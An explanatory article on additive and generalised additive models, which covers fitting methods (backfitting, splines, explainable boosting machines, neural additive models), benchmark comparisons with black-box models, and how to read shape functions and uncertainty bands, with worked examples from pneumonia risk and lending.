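# Glass-box and black-box models: how additive and generalised additive models trade predictive power for interpretability

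## What additive models are and why they are called glass-box

Additive models are statistical models that predict an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one for each piece of information about a case. Each contribution follows a curve that anyone can plot and read. The main competitors of additive models are neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, which may predict better, but nobody can read their workings in that way. A hospital or lender with a table of past cases often has to choose between a model it can read and one that may be more accurate.

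*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one such choice. In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor; guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still rejected the neural network. Another system in the project, which learned if-then rules, had produced a rule that predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that care lowered their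 risk of dying. But it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide who could go home. The researchers knew ways to repair the asthma problem in the neural network, but they had no good way to find other problems like it. They chose logistic regression because, although it had picked up the same pattern, it stored the pattern as a single weight that they could change.

Lenders face a similar choice today. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), logistic scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending, while boosted trees (long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) are an increasingly standard part of credit modelling. A scorecard divides each feature into ranges, assigns points to each range and adds up the points, so it is an additive model with steps in place of smooth curves.

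### From straight lines to curves

In a table of data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature, such as age, blood pressure or the number of missed payments. Another column holds the outcome. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "tabular" only for data in which every column is meaningful on its own, as age is but a single pixel of a photograph is not. A model is a formula that turns a case's features into a prediction, which may be a quantity or a probability. The modeller fits the formula to some rows, the training data, and judges it on rows held back, the test data. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem, they had 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and used 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing.

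The simplest formula in common use is the linear model:

prediction = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the values of the p features, b is a constant, and each feature has one weight β. The model is easy to read but rigid: a year of age counts for the same amount between 30 and 31 as between 80 and 81. An additive model keeps the sum and drops the rigidity. It replaces each product βⱼxⱼ with a function fⱼ(xⱼ), the shape function of feature j, which can bend in any way the data support:

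prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, show how additive models differ from linear ones, using 1,030 samples of concrete with compressive strength as the outcome. The fitted curve for cement is almost a straight line, so a linear model would have done well enough for that feature. The curves for water and for the age of the concrete bend sharply. A linear model has to summarise each of them with one slope, which fits worse and misleads anyone who tries to interpret it. They also generated 10,000 cases from a known formula, the sum of a straight line, a square, a square root, a logarithm, an exponential and a sine wave, each in its own feature, plus random noise. An additive model can fit such data perfectly apart from the noise, and each of its six plotted curves shows one term of the formula.

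The heights of the curves in the plots are arbitrary, because a modeller could add 5 to one curve and subtract 5 from another without changing any prediction. Modellers therefore usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the data. The constant b is then the average prediction, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is how far this value of feature j moves the prediction above or below that average.

### The link function

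A sum of curves can come out at any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. A generalised additive model (GAM) deals with this by passing the sum through one more function:

prediction = F(b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ))

The sum inside the brackets is the additive score, and F is the link function. The prediction is the mean outcome for cases with these features, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. If F leaves the score unchanged (the identity link), the GAM is the plain additive model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is the logistic function, F(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns a score of −2 into a probability of 0.12, a score of 0 into 0.50 and a score of 2 into 0.88. The additive score is then the logarithm of the odds, the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. If the constant is −2 and an applicant's missed payments contribute 0.8,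 age 0.5 and income −0.3, the score is −1 and the predicted probability of default is 0.27.

The literature uses "link" for two different functions. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, write the model as g(mean) = score and call g, the inverse of F, the link, as do many textbooks. Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, apply F to the sum and call F the link. Analysts normally choose F in advance to suit the kind of outcome, but Horowitz and Mammen estimate it from the data along with the curves.

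### Interactions

The additive form rules something out. Two features interact, in the definition of Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, if the effect of changing one of them depends on the value of the other. A small table makes this concrete. Suppose a lender sorts past borrowers by debt and by whether they have ever missed a payment, and finds these (invented) rates of default:

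| | Low debt | High debt | Effect of high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no missed payment | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Probability, missed payment | 25% | 50% | +25 points |
| Log-odds, no missed payment | −2.20 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| Log-odds, missed payment | −1.10 | 0.00 | +1.10 |

High debt and a missed payment interact on the probability scale, since high debt adds 15 percentage points for borrowers with a clean record and 25 for those who have missed a payment. They do not interact in log-odds, because high debt triples the odds of default in both groups, which adds 1.10 to the score. A GAM with a logistic link therefore reproduces all four probabilities exactly by starting at −2.20 and adding 1.10 for high debt and 1.10 for a missed payment. An additive model with the identity link cannot do this. Whether features interact depends on the scale, which is why a link learned from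 the data can absorb some interactions.

A GAM with a logistic link cannot represent every interaction between features. If the borrowers with high debt and a missed payment defaulted at 80% instead of 50%, high debt would have to add 2.48 to the score for borrowers with a missed payment and 1.10 for those without, but the GAM must add the same amount for both groups. It has three adjustable numbers here (a constant and one for each feature) and four probabilities to match. A pair term, which is a function of two features at once, would supply a fourth adjustable number.

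An additive model can completely miss how features determine an outcome. Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, give the example of an outcome equal to the product of two features. If both features vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1, raising the first raises the outcome when the second is positive and lowers it when the second is negative, so the effects cancel on average. The best additive fit is then a flat line for each feature, even though the two features together determine the outcome completely.

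### Glass-box models, black-box models and post-hoc explanations

A glass-box model is one whose parts a person can inspect to see exactly how it makes predictions. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) expresses the same idea by requiring that the predictive function be fully observable over the whole range of possible inputs. Additive models and GAMs meet this requirement because each of their parts is a function of one feature. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used Microsoft software package, describes each shape function as a lookup table. To make a prediction, one looks up each feature's contribution, adds the contributions and applies the link. A loan officer with the printed curves and a calculator could reproduce every prediction and sort the contributions to see which features mattered most for one applicant.

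A black-box model is too complex for anyone to read in this way. Every split in a forest of several hundred decision trees can be inspected, but no one can work out from the splits how the forest's predictions depend on age. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts proprietary models as black boxes. Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity, however, since a company can keep even a very simple scorecard secret.

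People who use a black-box model often add a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account that a separate method produces after training. Partial dependence, for example, sets one feature to a chosen value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values to trace a curve. The curve looks much like a shape function, but it averages over cases in which the feature's effect may differ greatly. For an additive model with the identity link, the partial dependence curve matches the shape function up to a constant, because the feature has the same effect in every case.

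Rudin argues that an explanation of a black-box model can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten is wrong in the other one, and the user does not know which case that is. The argument is strongest against explanations that people use in place of the model. It is weaker against an average that users understand to be an average, and Rudin proposes calling methods that only produce such averages "summaries of predictions".

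Readers can see exactly how a glass-box model makes its predictions, but the model can still describe the world poorly. In the pneumonia study, the asthma weight was visible but wrong as a guide to care. A visible model can also be hard to understand. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, cite Zachary Lipton's remark that a linear model with a great many features is no more interpretable in itself than a compact neural network. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, similarly argues that in GAMs with pair terms, the functions that current methods fit to pairs of features can have contours too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge, even though the software plots every one.

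### Why adding up curves also makes estimation easier

People usually choose additive models for their readability, but statisticians first valued the additive form because it helps with prediction from many features. The obvious way to predict without assuming a formula is to average the outcomes of similar past cases. This works well with one feature but fails with many, because almost no past case resembles a new one in every respect. Friedman and Stuetzle illustrate this with ten features spread evenly over their ranges. A neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each feature's range contains, on average, one ten-billionth of the data, so it is nearly always empty. To contain a tenth of the data, the neighbourhood has to cover about 80% of every range, and the cases in it are then hardly similar. Statisticians call this problem the curse of dimensionality.

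An additive model avoids the problem because it doesn't require cases that are similar in every feature. To estimate the curve for age, it can use every patient of about the right age, after accounting for the other features' contributions. If ten features are each divided into ten ranges, an additive model has 100 heights to estimate, compared with ten billion for an unrestricted surface.

Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that, under mild conditions, estimates of an additive model's curves approach their targets at the same rate with any number of features as with one. For curves with two derivatives, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases. For an equally smooth but unrestricted surface in ten features, the best possible rate is n^(−1/7). Halving the error takes between five and six times as much data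 for the additive curves and 128 times as much for the unrestricted surface.

The target in the theorem is what Stone calls the closest additive approximation, the sum of single-feature curves with the smallest expected squared distance from the true function. If the true function is additive, the two are identical. If it contains interactions, more data will bring the estimate closer to the approximation but won't narrow the gap between the approximation and the true function. An additive model can still predict better on a small dataset, since a flexible model may lose more accuracy through noisy estimation than it gains by allowing for interactions.

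### Origins

Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, credit the additive model to Friedman and Stuetzle, whose paper appeared in its final form in 1981. That paper treats the model as a restricted version of projection pursuit regression, which adds up curves of weighted combinations of features and so can represent the product that an additive model cannot. Friedman and Stuetzle noted that the restricted version was often easier to interpret. After Stone had developed the theory, Hastie and Tibshirani combined the additive model with the generalised linear models of the 1970s, which already had link functions but allowed only straight-line effects, and named the result the generalised additive model (GAM). Their 1990 book, also titled *Generalized Additive Models*, covered the subject at length. Machine-learning researchers returned to GAMs in the 2010s,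 when Lou and colleagues built the curves from decision trees. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes GAMs as a central family of glass-box models.

Anyone building or judging an additive model first considers how to fit the curves, then reads them and checks whether they can be trusted. If the curves alone miss too much, the next step is to learn the link function or add terms for selected pairs of features. The last step is to measure the remaining gap in predictive power to a black-box model and decide whether it is worth closing.

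## Fitting the curves with splines, boosted trees or neural networks

A modeller cannot estimate one curve of an additive model in isolation. To find how much age adds to a patient's risk, the modeller has to subtract the contributions of the other features, such as blood pressure, but those contributions depend on the curve for age. Fitting procedures therefore either solve for all the curves together or repeatedly improve them one after another.

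### Backfitting

The classic way of improving the curves in turn is backfitting. It starts with the average outcome as the constant and every curve flat at zero, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the constant and all the curves except the first from the outcomes. The remainders are the residuals for feature 1.
2. Smooth these residuals against feature 1, and let the result replace the old curve f₁.
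3. Do the same for every other feature, always using the newest versions of the other curves. One pass through all the features is a sweep.
4. Repeat the sweeps until the curves stop changing.

Six rows of invented data show how it works. Two rows have x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and outcome 10. Two have x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and outcome 20. One has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and outcome 14, and the last has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and outcome 16. The mean outcome is 15. Since each feature takes only two values, smoothing just means averaging.

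In the rows with x₁ = 0, the outcomes differ from the mean by −5, −5 and +1, which average −3. The rows with x₁ = 1 give +3 in the same way. After subtracting this first version of f₁, the rows with x₂ = 0 have −2, −2 and −4 left over, so f₂ starts at −2.67 there and at +2.67 in the other rows. Further sweeps change both curves:

| Sweep | f₁ at x₁ = 0 / 1 | f₂ at x₂ = 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 / +3.00 | −2.67 / +2.67 |
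| 2 | −2.11 / +2.11 | −2.96 / +2.96 |
| 3 | −2.01 / +2.01 | −3.00 / +3.00 |
| Limit | −2 / +2 | −3 / +3 |

The limit reproduces all six outcomes exactly. The first sweep attributes too much to x₁ because the two features are correlated. Outcomes average 6 points higher in the rows with x₁ = 1, and backfitting at first attributes the whole gap to x₁. But two-thirds of those rows also have x₂ = 1, compared with one-third of the rows with x₁ = 0. Since x₂ adds 6 points, this difference of one-third accounts for 2 points of the gap, and x₁ accounts for the other 4. If backfitting had started with x₂, it would have attributed too much to x₂ instead.

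Each new sweep multiplies the remaining error by the square of the correlation between the features. Here the correlation is one-third, so each sweep divides the error by nine. With a correlation of 0.95, it would take about 22 sweeps to cut the error to a tenth. If the modeller stops too early, the curves depend on the order of the columns.

### Splines and the smoothness penalty

Backfitting works with any smoother. The traditional choice is a spline, which builds a curve as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, for instance a set of smooth bumps spread over the feature's range:

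fⱼ(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + β_K b_K(x)

Only the weights are unknown, so the whole additive model becomes a linear regression with more columns, and a computer can solve for all the curves at once without any sweeps. With many basis functions, though, the curves will bend to follow noise. Penalised least squares discourages this by choosing the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − predictionᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

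The second derivative fⱼ″ measures how quickly the slope changes. It is zero for a straight line and large for a wiggly curve. A very large λ therefore forces every curve towards a straight line, and a λ near zero lets the curves bend to fit individual data points.

Software usually sets λ from the data, often by minimising the generalised cross-validation score. This score is the average squared error on the training data divided by (1 − d/n)², where n is the number of rows and d is the effective number of parameters in the curves. With 100 rows, going from 5 effective parameters to 20 lowers the score only if it cuts the squared training error by more than 29%.

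For yes-or-no outcomes, the modeller keeps the penalty but replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what happened. The usual algorithm for this method, called penalised likelihood, solves a series of weighted least-squares problems. In each round, it takes the current additive score s and probability p of every case and computes a working outcome s + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then refits the curves to the working outcomes, giving each case the weight p(1 − p). For example, a case with a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 and the outcome yes gets a working outcome of 2 and a weight of 0.25.

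The remaining choices are how many basis functions to allow and whether a feature needs a curve at all. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (Shankar and Cohen, 2026) uses a search algorithm to make these choices on California Housing, a dataset of house values with eight features from the 1990 census. For each feature, the search could fit a spline, fit a straight line or drop the feature. Over five random splits, the most accurate models it found had an average error of 0.652 (in hundreds of thousands of dollars), only 3% lower than the 0.673 of a default model with up to 25 basis functions per feature. The plots differed more. On one split, the default model's curve for house age was wiggly, while the search dropped that feature.

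### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from small decision trees instead of basis functions. The smallest useful tree has two leaves: it cuts a feature's range at one point and gives one number to the cases below the cut and another to those above. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, write the training procedure out in full. Leaving out pair terms, it runs like this:

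1. Divide each numerical feature into bins once, at the start, typically with equal numbers of cases in each. Every category of a categorical feature gets a bin of its own.
2. Set the constant to the best single prediction and all the curves to zero.
3. Compute the residuals, which for a yes-or-no outcome are the differences between the outcomes (1 or 0) and the predicted probabilities. Fit a tiny tree to them using the first feature only, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve. The fraction is the learning rate.
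4. Recompute the residuals, move to the next feature, and keep cycling for thousands of rounds. Stop when predictions for held-out cases no longer improve.
5. Repeat everything on other random subsets of the data, called bags, and average the resulting curves.

After training, only the sum of the trees is kept. It has one value per bin, so the finished curve is a step function, even if it looks smooth in a plot.

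Nori and colleagues say that the very low learning rate is meant to make the order of the features irrelevant. In the six-row example, a learning rate of 0.1 means that the first visit to x₁ raises its effect to ±0.30 instead of ±3. Almost all of the residual is therefore left when x₂ is fitted, and its effect becomes ±0.36, nearly the ±0.37 it would have had if it had been fitted first. The two effects approach their final values together, so neither feature gets all the shared credit early on. Boosting also only adds corrections to each curve, whereas backfitting discards the curve and refits it from scratch.

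The software stopped following the plain cycle by default in February 2024, according to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a page of InterpretML's documentation. Training now begins with several hundred heavily regularised rounds that give the curves a smooth basic shape, and it mixes the cycle with greedy steps that update whichever feature is currently expected to improve the model most. According to the page, this may change the curves as well as improve accuracy, so plots from older and newer versions can differ on identical data. The software's other defaults for predicting quantities are 1,024 bins, two-leaf trees, a learning rate of 0.04 and 16 bags.

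These settings seem to need little tuning. InterpretML's tuning guide, *Hyperparameters*, says that changing them brings only a modest gain in accuracy and that using more than 14 bags brings no benefit, whereas Nori and colleagues had recommended 100 in 2019 for the best results. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, ran an automated search over the settings on three datasets. The AUC stayed at 0.929 on census incomes and 0.983 on card fraud, and fell from 0.887 to 0.886 on heart disease. The tuned settings did speed up training, which took 26 seconds instead of 240 on the income data.

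EBMs are weaker on theory. Statisticians can derive confidence intervals for backfitted GAMs, but for a standard EBM they have to refit the model on many resampled datasets. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this refitting by changing step 3 to keep a running average of all the trees so far, instead of adding each new tree to the sum. The curves then converge to a limit with an explicit formula, which gives confidence bands. The paper also proves that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), the best possible rate for curves whose slope stays below some bound. That condition excludes sudden jumps, which are a main reason for using trees.

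### Neural additive models and shared basis functions

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) introduced the neural additive model (NAM), which gives each feature its own small neural network. Network j takes the value of feature j and outputs a single number, fⱼ(xⱼ). The model adds these numbers to a constant and applies the link. Training adjusts the weights of all the networks at once, in small steps that reduce the prediction error, so no feature is fitted before the others. The final model usually averages several such sets of networks.

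The most important choice is the type of unit inside the networks. Ordinary networks are biased towards smooth functions, as Agarwal and colleagues showed with a memorisation test. They took 100 evenly spaced inputs, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels for each. A network with 1,024 standard units, trained for 10,000 passes through the data, still produced a fairly smooth curve that missed most of the ups and downs. To fix this, they proposed the exp-centred unit, which multiplies the shifted input by e^w instead of w. A weight of 4 then gives a slope of about 55, so small changes in the weights can create a steep jump. Networks of these units fit the random pattern well, so they will also fit noise unless the modeller constrains them, for example by switching off random units during training (dropout) and penalising large outputs.

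Separate networks become expensive when there are many features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, went back to the idea behind splines, a weighted sum of basis functions, but let a neural network learn the basis functions and made all the features share them:

fⱼ(x) = aⱼ₁h₁(x) + aⱼ₂h₂(x) + … + aⱼ_B h_B(x)

In the model proposed by Radenovic and colleagues, all features share one network that takes a single number and returns B basis functions. Each feature has only its own B weights for combining them. In a typical set-up with B = 100, the shared network has 62,820 parameters and each feature adds about 100, while a neural additive model (NAM) needs about 6,400 per feature. The two models are about the same size at ten features. At 100 features the NAM is nearly nine times as large, and the original NAM software trains about 20 times more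 slowly. Radenovic and colleagues also report that NAM curves often differ between training runs on the same data, mainly where there are few cases, and that sharing the basis functions makes the curves much more stable.

### Tables with many useless features

A plain additive model fits a curve to every feature, so a useless feature gets a curve that fits noise. With more features than rows, ordinary backfitting breaks down. *Sparse Additive Models* (Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues, 2007) addresses both problems with a method called SpAM, which adds one step to backfitting. SpAM smooths the residuals for feature j as usual, then measures the size sⱼ of the resulting curve, which is the square root of its average squared height. It multiplies the curve by 1 − λ/sⱼ, or by zero if that number is negative. With λ = 1, a curve of size 4 shrinks to size 3, and a curve of size 0.8 becomes zero.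 The value of λ controls how many features stay in the model, while the smoother separately controls how wiggly their curves are.

Ravikumar and colleagues took data on 506 Boston suburbs with ten features and added 20 useless ones, half of them random numbers and half shuffled copies of the real features. SpAM removed all 20, but it also removed four of the ten real features, including the age of the houses and the tax rate, which earlier studies of the same data had kept. The researchers also trained a spam filter on only 300 emails with 57 features. With the best penalty, the filter dropped 20 curves and misclassified 10.8% of the other emails. With weaker penalties that kept every feature, it misclassified between 11.2% and 12.6%. They chose the penalty using those same emails, so 10.8% somewhat understates the error rate on new emails.

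They also proved that SpAM finds exactly the right features as the data grow, even if the number of features grows far faster than the number of rows. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the useful features don't predict any useless one too closely. Real tables with many near-duplicate columns will often violate this. The penalty also flattens the curves it keeps, so their heights understate the effects. Later work refined the algorithm, and *Sparse Additive Model using Symmetric Nonnegative Definite Smoothers* (2014) reports better results than SpAM's in numerical studies.

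### Which learner predicts best

In 2012, Lou and colleagues ran the first large comparison, on six regression and six classification datasets. They fitted splines by penalised least squares, boosting and backfitting, and they fitted single, bagged and boosted trees with 2 to 16 leaves. For comparison, they added linear models and full-complexity models such as random forests, which average many deep trees and can use any interaction. They left one dataset, the synthetic one with the known formula, out of the averages. The averages below are scaled so that the penalised splines have an error of 1.

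| Model | Concrete (typical error) | Spam emails (% wrong) | Letters (% wrong) | Average, regression | Average, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 10.43 | 7.67 | 27.54 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| GAM, penalised splines | 5.67 | 6.43 | 17.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GAM, boosted bagged trees | 4.89 | 4.78 | 17.21 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 4.98 | 4.48 | 6.23 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

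Lou and colleagues concluded that small bagged trees beat splines and that GAMs come much closer to full-complexity models than to linear ones, but the results varied a lot between datasets. Trees cut the splines' error by 26% on spam and 14% on concrete, while on the other nine real datasets they ranged from 8% better to 2% worse. The gap between GAMs and random forests in classification comes largely from one task, telling the first half of the alphabet from the second, where interactions evidently matter a lot. Without that task, the random forests' average would be 0.89 instead of 0.80.

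Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with EBMs and other models on four datasets: deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II), card fraud, California Housing and FICO credit scores. Higher AUCs and lower errors are better.

| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | Housing (error) | FICO (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
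| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees, unrestricted | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Neural network, unrestricted | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The NAM and the EBM are level: each wins twice, by margins no larger than the variation between test folds. (The paper defines its AUC as the area under a different curve, the precision-recall curve. But its fraud scores almost match the ordinary AUCs that Nori and colleagues published for card fraud, so the definition is probably a slip.)

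Both tables are old, and the software has changed since. More recent results suggest that the choice of learner matters less than whether the curves can be nonlinear at all. *FlagGAM* (2026) tests a very crude additive model on six classification datasets, with 1,000 random splits each. The model gives each numerical feature at most one low and one high cutoff. An EBM without pair terms beat logistic regression by 0.006 to 0.034 in AUC, and the crude model achieved at least half of that gain on every dataset.

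California Housing looks like an exception. Shankar and Cohen's tuned splines had an error of 0.652, against 0.557 for Agarwal and colleagues' EBM. The comparison is rough because the two studies split the data differently, but even the best of the five spline results was 0.623. Geography is a likely reason: the NAM's curve for longitude jumps sharply around San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a spline with a couple of dozen basis functions would blur those jumps. Trees are therefore the safer first choice for data with real thresholds. When the effects are gradual and the dataset is small, splines give up little accuracy and have a better-developed theory of uncertainty.

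### How each method fails

Splines fail by smoothing too much. Lou and colleagues refitted their models on ten random samples of each regression dataset and found that splines changed little from sample to sample but were sometimes biased. Many real effects are abrupt. For example, water freezes at a particular temperature, and doctors and lenders act on cutoffs. A spline turns such a jump into a ramp, so its predictions are too high on one side and too low on the other. This shows up as a run of residuals with one sign just before the cutoff and the opposite sign just after it.

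Splines are also unstable where data are sparse. In the spam data, few emails contain many exclamation marks or dollar signs, and at those high counts the spline curves rose or fell steeply, with very wide confidence intervals. The tree-based curves changed less there, because a tree gives every case beyond its last cut the same value, so its curve goes flat when there are too few cases to justify another cut. A reader can easily mistake that flat end for evidence that the effect levels off.

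Trees have the opposite weakness: they fit noise. On a dataset about the state of multi-user computers, boosted trees had an error of 2.68 with 2 leaves and 7.07 with 16. Backfitting with trees did even worse in classification, where some runs never converged. In a plot, the noise appears as small, jagged jumps that have no plausible explanation and tend to move when the modeller refits on another bag. More bags and more smoothing rounds reduce these jumps, but too much smoothing brings back the splines' problem. InterpretML's worked example, *Smoothing EBMs*, raises the number of smoothing rounds to 5,000.

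A NAM with standard units can smooth over real jumps, while one with exp-centred units can add jumps that aren't in the data. A NAM's curves also vary widely from one run to the next where there are few cases. Agarwal and colleagues show this by plotting the curves of all the networks in the ensemble on top of one another, with shading to mark how many cases lie in each region. These problems cannot be detected from accuracy alone. On the intensive-care data, NAMs with the two types of unit had almost the same AUC, about 0.829, but one set of curves was much more jagged than the other, and different learners can even produce curves that contradict each other.

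## Reading a feature's effect from its curve

You can read a curve the same way whichever learner produced it, by finding its zero line and units, following its shape, and checking how much data each part is based on. The age curve in the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is good for practice because most people already have some idea of what it should look like.

### Zero, units and shape

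Once a curve is centred, its zero line marks the feature's average contribution. Centring also lets an analyst delete a curve without changing the average score.

In an EBM, the constant then equals the average score. Under a logistic link, converting that score to a probability does not generally give the average probability. Two patients with scores of −4 and 0 have an average score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%, but their individual probabilities are 1.8% and 50%, which average 26%.

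The vertical axis is in the units of the score. With an identity link, these are the units of the outcome, such as dollars. With a logistic link, they are log-odds, where a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.72 and a rise of 0.1 raises the odds by about 10%.

The age curve stays at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It then climbs slowly until about 66 and faster after that, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, where it roughly levels off. Ignoring the pair terms that involve age, an 86-year-old's score is 0.62 higher than that of a 40-year-old with the same values for every other feature, so the odds of dying are 1.86 times as high. Centring doesn't affect this comparison, because it shifts both points on the curve by the same amount.

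Flat stretches and jumps are harder to interpret. The curve comes from boosted trees, and it is flat below age 50 because the trees rarely found a useful place to split there. It also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement at around 65, which could change people's activity and health insurance. The jump at 86 may come from doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact.

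### How much data lies beneath

A feature's curve has a height even at values where there are no cases. In the pneumonia model, the heart-rate curve is high for very slow and very fast hearts and flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. No patient in the data has a recorded rate in that flat range, because the dataset uses 0 for rates that were normal or missing, and 91% of patients have a 0. The flat section could easily be mistaken for a sensible finding about normal heart rates, so Caruana and colleagues recommend showing a histogram of the data with each curve.

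A feature's curve can be as misleading where there are few training cases as where there are none. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an EBM on 70% of 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways (lateral spreading). The curve for groundwater depth was negative below 0.7 metres, so very shallow groundwater lowered the predicted risk. Physically, it should raise the risk, because it leaves more of the soil saturated and able to liquefy. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at just 2 of them, compared with 42% of all sites. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that those sites had a type of soil that resists spreading, which the model had no feature for.

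### Uncertainty bands

An uncertainty band shows how far a curve might move if the model were refitted to new data. Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to 100 random subsets of the patients and drew bars of one standard deviation either side of the average curve. They call these pseudo-error bars because no theory guarantees how often they contain the true value, but the bars are still useful for reading the curve. They are fairly tight around age 67, so the jump there may be real. Above 90 they are wide, and an apparent fall in risk after 100 is probably noise.

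Another method derives the band from the curvature of the fitting criterion: the more sharply the fit worsens when a height changes, the better the data determine that height. Salvadé and Hillel do this for curves made of cubic pieces. In the simplest case, with a logistic link and one height per bin, their standard error is

1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over the cases in the bin and p is each case's predicted probability. For a bin of 400 cases with probabilities of 10%, the 95% band is ±0.33. For a bin of 21 such cases it is ±1.43, more than twice the whole range of the age curve. The formula treats all the other heights as known, so the band can only be too narrow compared with the full calculation, and it will be much too narrow if features are strongly correlated.

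Fang and colleagues worked out bands for their version of the EBM, which averages its trees instead of adding them up. After many rounds, each height of a curve settles at a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. If the weights are r₁ to rₙ and the outcomes contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the height is σ√(Σ rᵢ²), and the 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If a height were the average of 100 outcomes, for example, each weight would be 0.01 and the standard error would be σ/10. The software calculates on bins, so the time to compute a band doesn't grow with the number of cases.

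They used 1,000 synthetic cases with a known additive formula to compare this method with an ordinary EBM refitted on 250 resampled datasets. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals for the whole prediction that contained their target, so it should be about 95%.

| Features | Coverage, EBM | Coverage, new method | Interval width, EBM / new | Typical error, EBM / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.0% | 95.1% | 0.39 / 2.61 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
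| 10 | 37.3% | 95.1% | 0.55 / 3.07 | 0.54 / 0.79 |
| 15 | 45.3% | 94.5% | 0.68 / 3.52 | 0.56 / 0.90 |
| 20 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 0.80 / 3.90 | 0.58 / 1.00 |

The EBM's very low coverage probably reflects an unfair comparison. Fang and colleagues seem to have counted how often the intervals contained new, noisy outcomes. Refitting an EBM on resampled data only measures how much the fitted model varies, so the resulting intervals were too narrow to account for that noise. For both methods, the squared error rises almost in a straight line with the number of features, starting from about 0.25 at zero features, as one would expect if the errors included outcome noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coverage figures also fit this explanation, since a normally distributed error of typical size 0.51 falls inside an interval 0.39 wide about 29% of the time.

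The table also shows that the new method's error is 29% higher than the EBM's with 5 features and 72% higher with 20, so its bands belong to a less accurate model. The evidence for the bands around single curves is a simulation with four features, in which Fang and colleagues report good coverage. Their theory assumes that the true relationship is additive and that the noise is equally large everywhere, and they leave yes-or-no outcomes such as death from pneumonia to future work. Each band also applies to only one value of a feature, so even with exactly 95% coverage, a curve with 100 heights would have five outside their bands on average.

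### From contributions to a probability

In a hypothetical model with a constant of −2, a patient with no other contributions has a risk of 12%. If the patient's age contributes +0.8, the score rises to −1.2 and the risk to 23%. If blood pressure then contributes +0.5, the score rises to −0.7 and the risk to 33%. When the other contributions are zero, these steps are the model's complete and exact calculation.

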